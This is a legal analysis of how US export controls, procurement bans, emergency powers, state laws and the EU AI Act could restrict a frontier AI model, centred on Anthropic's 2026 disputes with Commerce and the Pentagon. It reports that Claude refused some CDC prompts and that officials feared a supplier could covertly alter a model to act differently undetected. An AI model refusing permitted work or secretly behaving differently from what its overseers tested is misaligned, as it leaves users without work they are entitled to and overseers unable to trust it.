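Commerce could argue that access eventually gives away the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train its own model. Anthropic has often accused Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek of doing this to Claude, which makes the argument uncomfortable for Anthropic to answer. Harvard Law Review responds that the possibility of distillation is just another form of potential access. This seems right for ordinary users, since a few hundred prompts about tax law don't transfer the technology. Commerce's argument is stronger against an organised campaign of millions of queries, and might support an order aimed at the accounts involved. Even then, the distiller gets a new and usually weaker model, not the original weights.

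Rozenshtein offers a different theory, in which the controlled item is the model's answer. If a foreign user gets instructions from a model for building or operating something that the EAR control, such as software for cyberattacks, those instructions may be "technology", and the developer has clearly sent them to the user. This avoids the dispute about release. A security consultant who emailed the same instructions to a client abroad could be exporting technology, and Part 734 has no exception for messages written by a machine.

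But the theory covers individual answers, whereas the June letter covered everything the models might produce. Lutnick did not mention outputs or name any controlled item that they would help to make. Harvard Law Review adds that future outputs are again only potential access. To justify a complete ban, Rozenshtein writes, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The EAR also excludes information that is already public, and Anthropic says that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were all known. In its 2009 opinion, BIS also said that a provider is not the exporter of data that a user generates with its service, though it was thinking of customers running their own programs.

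Commerce could also invoke a provision on software keys. Since December 2024, a key that lets a customer use software has needed the same authorization as the software. Commerce could argue that the credential a customer uses to access a model through an API is such a key. This argument has some basis, because the provision does not say that the customer must hold a copy of the software. However, the provision ties the key to a license requirement for exporting the software, so it assumes that someone has exported the software or is about to.

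A narrower power, section 744.6 of the EAR, would avoid most of these difficulties. It restricts what Americans may do to support certain weapons programmes and, since BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), certain military intelligence bodies. It can apply to services. BIS said in 2009 that a cloud provider whose service was not covered by the rest of the EAR could still violate this section if it knew that the service would directly assist a listed weapons activity. Commerce would have a stronger legal case for using the section to stop a developer from serving a known front for Chinese military intelligence, but the section would not support an order against every foreign customer.

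### Do the cited powers fit an order covering all foreign persons?

#### Military intelligence: 15 C.F.R. § 744.22

Lutnick's first power covers "specific exports" that might reach military intelligence. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also includes embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea.

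BIS can rely on either the end use or the end user. A military-intelligence end use is defined narrowly as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items from certain control lists in support of a military intelligence body. Looking for flaws in a foreign bank's software doesn't obviously qualify. The definition of an end user is easier to satisfy because it includes any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a listed country's armed forces, wherever it is located, with Russia's GRU as a named example. Harvard Law Review criticises Lutnick for not explaining which end uses the models made possible, but Commerce could answer that it was worried about the end users.

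The phrase "wherever located" gives Commerce its best argument for a worldwide order. A GRU officer can open an account in Toronto, and a provider that can't tell its users apart can't exclude him. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive capabilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls a license requirement for every foreign person, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. An order that broad is hard to reconcile with the word "specific". The same reasoning would let BIS require a worldwide license for any widely sold American product that a foreign intelligence officer might buy.

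The licensing rules show how badly the section fits ordinary customers. BIS reviews applications under it with a presumption of denial, and an applicant must provide all known information about the military intelligence use or user. A developer applying to serve a Canadian hospital would have no such information to provide, but its application would still face the presumption of denial.

#### Emerging technology: 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)

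The second power looks better suited to AI, since Congress wrote it for new technologies that the control list does not yet cover. It allows interim controls, which can be imposed by letter and are not limited to particular countries. But the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, requires the president to lead a continuing process, involving several departments, to identify technologies essential to national security. Commerce has not publicly pointed to any such finding about frontier models.

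The section also requires the Secretary, when setting the level of control, to consider which countries already face export restrictions, and the technology's potential users and uses. An order that restricts Canada and North Korea equally gives little sign that the Secretary considered either. The power also applies only to "technology", so Commerce could not rely on it if a court decided that a model was software. It covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers but does not mention remote access, so the broader statute leaves Commerce with the same problem about prompts.

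### Did Commerce follow the required process?

The two powers have different procedures. Section 744.22 lets BIS inform a company by individual notice, without a comment period or another department's agreement. The process for identifying technologies under § 4817 must "include a notice and comment period". It must also consider how the technology is developing abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether the controls would work.

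In their letter of 18 June, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the four House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through this process before treating the models as emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it had skipped it. (They cited § 4817(b)(2)(B) for the comment requirement, which is actually in (a)(2)(C). Anyone reusing their questions should correct this.)

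Commerce could plausibly reply that an interim control would be of little use if BIS had to wait for public comments before imposing one, and that the statute does not expressly require the comment period to come before every control. That may excuse the lack of comments but not the missing identification, because the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" apply to interim controls as well as permanent ones.

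Coordination is another weak point. Section 4817 lets the Secretary set the level of control "in coordination with" the Secretaries of Defense and State and other agency heads, as appropriate. Kessler's testimony that other agencies had not reviewed the letter is hard to reconcile with this, unless Commerce argues that "as appropriate" left the choice to Lutnick or that that day's White House meetings were enough coordination. A developer challenging a letter under this section should ask early for the record of any identification and any coordination.

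The House members' other questions are a useful list for a company that receives such a letter. They asked Lutnick to name every legal authority he relied on, explain the technical evaluations behind the order, and say who prepared them. They also asked whether other models, including open ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested all of them against the same standard. Finally, they asked whether Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers or make a general rule with public comment.

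### Does an exclusion apply?

Technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are "published", which § 734.7 defines as being made available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, for example on a public website. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exclusion because it covers widely disseminated software. The argument looks weak because, although Fable 5 was widely available to use, Anthropic never gave the public a copy to pass on. Section 734.7 does mention subscriptions open to anyone, but these are subscriptions to the published information itself, and a Claude subscriber receives answers, not the model.

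Another exclusion, which has had less attention, bars the Secretary from using § 4817 to control technology described in § 1702(b), a part of the emergency economic powers law that protects "informational materials" such as publications. Section 4817 therefore shares this limit with the emergency powers law, although Harvard Law Review presents export control as lacking it. Section 744.22 does lack it. It is unsettled whether a model or its answers count as informational materials. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, raised the question in a lawsuit on 23 June.

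### Four cases

#### A foreign engineer in California

Suppose an engineer with French citizenship and no green card works on a model's weights in San Francisco. If weights are technology, her employer makes a deemed export to France when it lets her inspect or copy them. A deemed export does not by itself require a license. Now that the 4E091 entry is gone, the weights are probably EAR99 unless another list entry covers them, and most releases of EAR99 technology need no license. Under a letter like the June one, her employer would need a license immediately.

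The employer's best defence would be to show that nothing was released. Theoretical access does not count as a release, so it matters whether the employee opened the files. Her employer could keep her working by removing her access to the weights and letting her use the model through an internal interface. That would not work if the letter also covers use, as Lutnick's did. Handing over a password while knowing that it will lead to an unauthorised release requires the same permission as the release.

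#### A user in Toronto

Suppose a Canadian customer sends prompts from Toronto to a server in Oregon. The deemed-export rule does not apply, because the customer is not in the United States. Commerce would need to show that a controlled item was actually transmitted to Canada, but only the model's answer is sent there, and most answers are not technology under any definition. Canada is not among the countries in § 744.22, so Commerce would also need a reason to think that a listed military intelligence body might gain access.

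This is the government's weakest case, and also the commercially important part of the June order. A developer that receives a letter covering such users still has to obey it or risk penalties while challenging it.

#### Weights in a data centre abroad

Copying weights from Oregon to a server in Ireland is an export in the ordinary sense, so Commerce needs no new legal theory to regulate it. The developer can argue only that the cited power doesn't cover the destination or that Commerce didn't follow the required process. The weights remain subject to the EAR after they arrive. Moving them from Ireland to Singapore is a reexport, and giving them to a different user within Ireland is an in-country transfer.

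Sending or storing unclassified technology abroad is not an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to the required standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt it, and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A backup copy of a model's weights could meet these conditions, but a copy in use probably could not, because the servers have to decrypt the weights to run the model.

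If a model's weights were already abroad when a letter arrived, continuing to run them in the same place for the same operator is not obviously a new export, reexport or transfer. A developer with foreign data centres might therefore have an argument for keeping a service running there that it would not have for its American servers. Acting on that argument without talking to BIS first would be risky, because each new foreign customer raises the dispute about access again.

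#### Weights published openly

Weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download and share are outside the EAR, so an is-informed letter cannot restrict them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after release, but only at the right chokepoints.

A developer that makes users apply for access, or forbids them to redistribute the files, may not have published the weights in the legal sense. Until the upload, the weights are unpublished and BIS can send a letter about them, so a developer that plans an open release is most exposed in the days just before it. A model that comes from fundamental research the developer intends to publish may be outside the EAR even before the upload. Voluntarily submitting such research to the US government for review does not forfeit this protection, as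 long as the developer releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls.

BIS could narrow the exclusion by regulation, as it has already done for some encryption software and for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. Both stay subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online.

### A general control through 0Y521

BIS could put the general control that Mayer Brown suggested in 0Y521, a category on the control list for items that BIS controls temporarily while it decides whether they need a permanent entry or belong in EAR99. The Y is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so a model would go under 0D521 as software or 0E521 as technology. BIS would have to describe the covered models in technical terms, and the control would apply to every developer whose model met the description.

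A list entry would be better for developers than a surprise letter, because they could check a planned model against published parameters. It would also give BIS a firm answer to the first of the five questions, which BIS has lacked for model weights since it deleted 4E091. But the entry would only identify the item, and would not make a prompt from Toronto an export. That would require BIS to change the definition of "export" or "release" in Part 734, or Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. A company that sells mostly through an app or a programming interface has more reason to watch for those changes than for a new list entry.

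## Other federal powers: purchasing bans, emergency powers and defence production

Export controls limit who may receive a model. The federal government can also refuse to buy from a developer and make its contractors do the same, restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, or order a company to supply the government. In 2026 it used its purchasing powers against Anthropic, and the defence secretary threatened to invoke a defence production law to make the company supply Claude on his terms.

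### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. From March 2025 the Department of Defense (the court papers call it the Department of War) used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed some uses that the public version's terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

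In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told the Department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The Department did not want any supplier to be able to veto lawful military decisions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all the Department's AI contracts.

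Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

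### The ban and the two designations

In a post on 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave some, such as the Department of Defense, six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this meant that a cloud company with a defence contract could no longer sell computing power to Anthropic. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management cut off access to Claude that day, and the Treasury announced on 2 March that it was doing the same.

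The legal paperwork came after the announcements. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract, wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk Anthropic posed. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which differ in ways that later mattered in court. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military computer systems. It lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command, if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The secretary must first consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion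 is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered. The statute doesn't require him to warn the supplier.

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Before acting, an agency head must make the same two written findings as under § 3252 and also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond. In an urgent case, the agency head can act immediately and hear from the supplier as soon as practicable afterwards. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which is the only court that may review the exclusion.

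Neither statute lets the government take a model off the market.

### What the designation meant for contractors

On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products from all the Department's systems and networks within 180 days. He also told them to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The order was broader than § 3252, which covers only products meant for national security systems. The regulations under § 3252 also exclude equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally to a contract, so they would not stop a missile manufacturer's accountants from using Claude.

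Products that already contained Claude's work were a harder problem. Trade associations told the California court that their members had "no clear guidance" on what to do when something they sold to the government included work done with Anthropic's tools. A company might have had to find and replace code that Claude had helped write months earlier.

Some customers left even though the designation did not cover their work. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the ban. The company estimated that full enforcement would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government offered no evidence against these estimates.

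### The government's case

The Department mainly argued that it could not depend on a supplier that reserved the right to decide how the military used its product. Michael said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its two limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department before the ban that the company did not object to that use. The government also pointed to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

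The government's lawyers argued that these incidents had destroyed its trust in Anthropic, and that trust matters because nobody can fully inspect an AI model. A supplier with strong views could train a new version to behave differently in certain situations, and the Department's tests might miss it. Ending its own contracts would not have removed this risk, because Claude could still have reached the Department through subcontractors. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

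On free speech, the government argued that refusing a contract term is conduct, and that it would have found the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. It noted that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without penalty, and that the Department acted only after Anthropic turned down the clause. It also said that officials would not have kept negotiating after his public statements if those had been the problem. It asked the courts to defer to the Department's predictions about national security.

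### Judge Lin's rulings in California

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against the president's instruction, Hegseth's post and the § 3252 designation. She wrote that if the worry was about the chain of command, the Department "could just stop using Claude" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). She concluded that the measures seemed designed to punish the company for its public criticism, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". She also found no legitimate basis for inferring that a company that openly insisted on its terms might become a saboteur.

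Lin (2026) put the injunction on hold for seven days and stated that the Department could still choose another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Lin gave her final judgment on 27 August, after the government had produced its records. On free speech, she relied heavily on the Department's words. In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. Lin also noted that the fear of a secretly altered model would have remained even if Anthropic had accepted the clause, which made it hard to say that the refusal alone had caused the ban.

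Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that states its terms openly. The Department had also broken its own procedures. The record did not show which milder measures it had considered, and Michael had written the risk assessment, although the regulations assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. On due process, she ruled that the government should have heard from Anthropic before acting, because the government had shown no urgency. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Department should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, a chance to respond before labelling it a Chinese military company.

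Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic later showed that it has no access to models running on the Department's systems and that the Department tests each new model before using it. The government produced no contrary evidence and relied instead on the risk of tampering in future versions. It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

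Lin ruled that Anthropic was entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, and she refused the government's request for a seven-day delay. But Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using its products. Lin also distinguished a recent Ninth Circuit case in which a presidential order survived because it had a genuine security basis and the hostile remarks appeared only in accompanying talking points. A future president's order would therefore be much harder to overturn if it gave a plausible security reason and left out hostile remarks.

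### The D.C. Circuit case

Anthropic filed its challenge to the § 4713 designation in Washington on 9 March, the same day as its California suit. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In weighing the harms, the judges described Anthropic's as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They were unwilling to manage how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

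Under the two courts' orders, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, as MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explained. The Pentagon's chief technology officer had said in March that the ban stood despite Lin's injunction, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. He was largely right about the Department's own contracts, because the injunction did not cover § 4713.

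On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Katsas rejected the due process claim because the Department had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to respond. He rejected the free speech claim because the Department had acted in response to Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term, not its support for AI regulation.

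Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably an error for "did not", since that position would have supported the majority.

Both courts could be right, because they interpreted different statutes. A company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks fits § 4713, which covers "any person" who may "otherwise manipulate" how a product works, more easily than § 3252, which covers an "adversary" bent on subversion. The difficulty with the majority's reading is that almost any software supplier could qualify, because every supplier decides what its product will and won't do.

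The rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile, because the judges drew opposite conclusions about why the Department acted. Lin was also judging the posts and the government-wide ban, which concern about military systems does not explain. The evidence in her ruling also weakens the majority's reasoning. It indicates that the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the Department's systems. A dispute about those limits is therefore weak evidence that Claude would refuse an order. The majority's examples of actual refusals are better evidence, although the best documented one involved the commercial version of Claude.

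CCIA, a technology trade association, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier cases.

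On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, though it had not yet announced a decision. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, while Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's business with most other agencies. The Ninth Circuit appeal could also resume now that the D.C. Circuit panel has ruled.

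### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most US sanctions. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president can then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers most of the resulting sanctions and does not have to warn the people affected.

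The Act is fairly well suited to an order to stop serving particular foreigners. OFAC's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review notes, so the government would not face the dispute about whether remote access is an export. The Act is poorly suited to a ban on American users, because an American company serving an American customer usually involves no foreign property interest. A ban on all foreign users falls between these two cases. The president would need to explain how an emergency that began abroad justified cutting off users such as a hospital in Canada.

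Another obstacle is the Berman Amendment, the part of the Act that protects the import and export of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal district courts relied partly on this exemption in blocking the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, whose users share videos and messages. A developer could argue that a model's answers are also informational materials. The government could reply that OFAC has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists, whereas a model writes its answer after the customer asks. It could also argue that a model that finds software flaws is more like a tool than a book.

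In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in February 2026 that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include the power to impose tariffs. The decision does not help a developer much against a simple ban, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions. It is more useful against an unusual order, such as one that made a developer pay for permission to serve foreigners. Three of the six justices in the majority also reasoned that Congress must speak clearly before a president can claim powers of great economic importance. A developer could use that argument against a worldwide ban on a leading model, but a majority of the Court did not adopt it.

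### Executive Order 13873

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA in May 2019 to address foreign threats to American information and communications technology. It lets the Commerce Secretary, after consulting other agencies, prohibit transactions in technology from companies under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia. The Secretary must find that the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. Commerce normally sends the company an initial decision and gives it 30 days to respond. In 2024 the department used these powers to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

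The order is therefore much better suited to restricting a Chinese model than an American one. Commerce could use it to stop DeepSeek from offering its app in the United States, and perhaps to stop American companies from building the model into their products. Harvard Law Review calls the order an ill-fitting basis for the June restrictions on Anthropic, because it was written to address technology coming into the country, while Commerce wanted to stop an American model from going out. A domestic developer should still check whether its product contains a Chinese model, since a ban on that model could affect the developer indirectly.

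### The Defense Production Act

Unlike the other powers, the Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly used to make companies supply things. The president can require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence and to fulfil them ahead of its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected from claims by customers whose orders it had to delay. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so a company that receives an order should check that they are still in force.

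The simplest way to apply the Act to an AI developer would be to order it to provide an existing model to the military before other customers. If computing power were short, the public might then have slower access or none, although the order would not directly restrict the model. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used that power to require developers to report on the training of very large models.

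The law is unsettled on whether the government could use the Act to remove a developer's restrictions, as Hegseth proposed. Commerce's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on weapons and surveillance were regular terms, since they had been in its defence contracts from the start. The government could answer that Commerce can direct otherwise, and that a supplier's terms cannot override national defence.

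An order to lift those limits would not have required any change to Claude, because the limits were purely contractual. If the government had instead ordered Anthropic to train a version without built-in refusals, Anthropic could have argued that it had no such product to supply, and perhaps that the government was compelling it to speak.

Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead of carrying out the threat. Lin treated the threat as evidence against Hegseth, because invoking the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a military can depend on a product and distrust its supplier. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic might poison its own model, because an official who believed that would be unlikely to want to force the company to keep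 supplying it.

The table compares the powers as they would apply to a model.

| Power | Who may use it | Finding needed | Notice to the company | What it can and cannot do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential instruction to agencies | President | None set by a single statute | None set; due process may require it | Can end federal use; cannot ban private use | Suit against the agencies in a district court |
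| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Defence secretary | Exclusion is necessary against sabotage or subversion by an adversary; no milder measure is reasonably available | None under the statute; due process may require it | Can exclude a supplier from national security systems; cannot end contractors' other dealings with it | District court |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Head of an agency | Exclusion is necessary against sabotage or manipulation by any person; no milder measure is reasonably available | Before acting, or afterwards in an urgent case | Can exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts; cannot stop public sales | D.C. Circuit only, within 60 days |
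| IEEPA | President, usually through the Treasury | National emergency over a threat largely from abroad | None | Can block dealings with foreigners; cannot restrict informational materials or, in most cases, purely domestic use | District court |
| Executive Order 13873 | Commerce Secretary | Technology linked to a foreign adversary poses an undue or unacceptable risk | Normally 30 days to respond to an initial decision | Can ban a foreign adversary's model in the United States; a poor fit for an American model | District court |
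| Defense Production Act | President, through agencies | The order is necessary or appropriate for national defence | The order itself | Can require priority supply and information; power to remove a developer's restrictions is unsettled | District court |

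## Powers held by US states, the European Union and other governments

A developer that has satisfied the US federal government can still face restrictions from US states and other governments. Most state laws on frontier models only require developers to publish or report information. A developer that fails to do so risks a fine, but its model stays on the market. The European Commission, national privacy regulators and the Chinese government can block public access to a model or chatbot.

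### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 specifically regulate frontier developers, mainly by requiring disclosure. None of them requires a developer to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

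SB 53 can still restrict a release indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a developer commits in its framework not to release models above a certain level of risk and then releases one, the state attorney general can seek a penalty, though only up to $1 million per violation. Lawyers should therefore review a framework as carefully as they would a contract.

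New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The final text drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law, but commentary from 2025 often describes the earlier version. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and register with the state. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

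Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. A critical audit could give a regulator in another jurisdiction evidence for an order restricting a model, although the audit itself is not a permit.

State attorneys general can also use older laws against unfair business practices to ask a court to stop a company from offering a harmful product. In January 2026 California's attorney general demanded that xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, stop the creation of sexual images of people without their consent. Such a demand becomes binding only if a court agrees, so the developer normally gets a hearing first.

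### What federal pre-emption efforts have changed

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law, but attempts to pre-empt state AI laws have so far had little effect on these three. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome AI laws.

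An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Illinois enacted SB 315 seven months after the order, and New York had opened registration for developers by November 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers have to comply with these laws unless a court suspends one or Congress overrides them.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, which it exercises mostly through its AI Office. The Act's duties for providers, meaning companies that put models on the market, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy (Article 53), and those based outside the EU generally need a representative there (Article 54). The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with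 systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Article 55).

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, changed other parts of the Act that summer but not this date. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

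#### Requesting information: Article 91

Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request.

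Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". In some EU procedures, a company may decline to answer a simple request. The amended AI Act gives the term this meaning for finished AI systems, but Article 91 has no such option for models. The provider "shall supply" the information and can be fined for failing to do so. Providers should therefore treat these requests as mandatory despite the title.

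#### Evaluating the model: Article 92

The AI Office can test a model itself if it lacks enough information to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can also ask for the model weights, the servers that host them and every level of access that the provider's employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

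These demands could put an American developer in conflict with its own government. Under a letter like the one of 12 June, the developer would need a US license to give European officials access to a model, but refusing access could bring a European fine. A developer in this position should tell both governments early and ask the Commission to extend its deadline. The procedural rules allow an extension if the developer requests it before the deadline passes and gives reasons.

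The Commission can appoint outside experts for an evaluation. The provider can object that an expert is not independent, for example because of recent contracts with a competitor.

#### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model: Article 93

*Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU;
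- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The word "request" is misleading here too, because the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction and recall as the most extreme of these measures. However, Article 93 doesn't expressly require the Commission to try milder measures first. Nor does it expressly require an evaluation before a recall, although it does before risk-reduction measures. A provider could argue that it makes no sense to require less evidence for a harsher measure. The Commission could answer that its power is already limited, because any measure must be "necessary and appropriate".

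A provider can avoid a contested order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make those commitments binding and close the matter. The commitments would be set out in one formal decision, unlike those Anthropic made to Commerce.

#### Urgent interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural rules gives the Commission the power most like Commerce's June letter. Even before opening proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. It must first make a prima facie finding (one based on how the evidence looks at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

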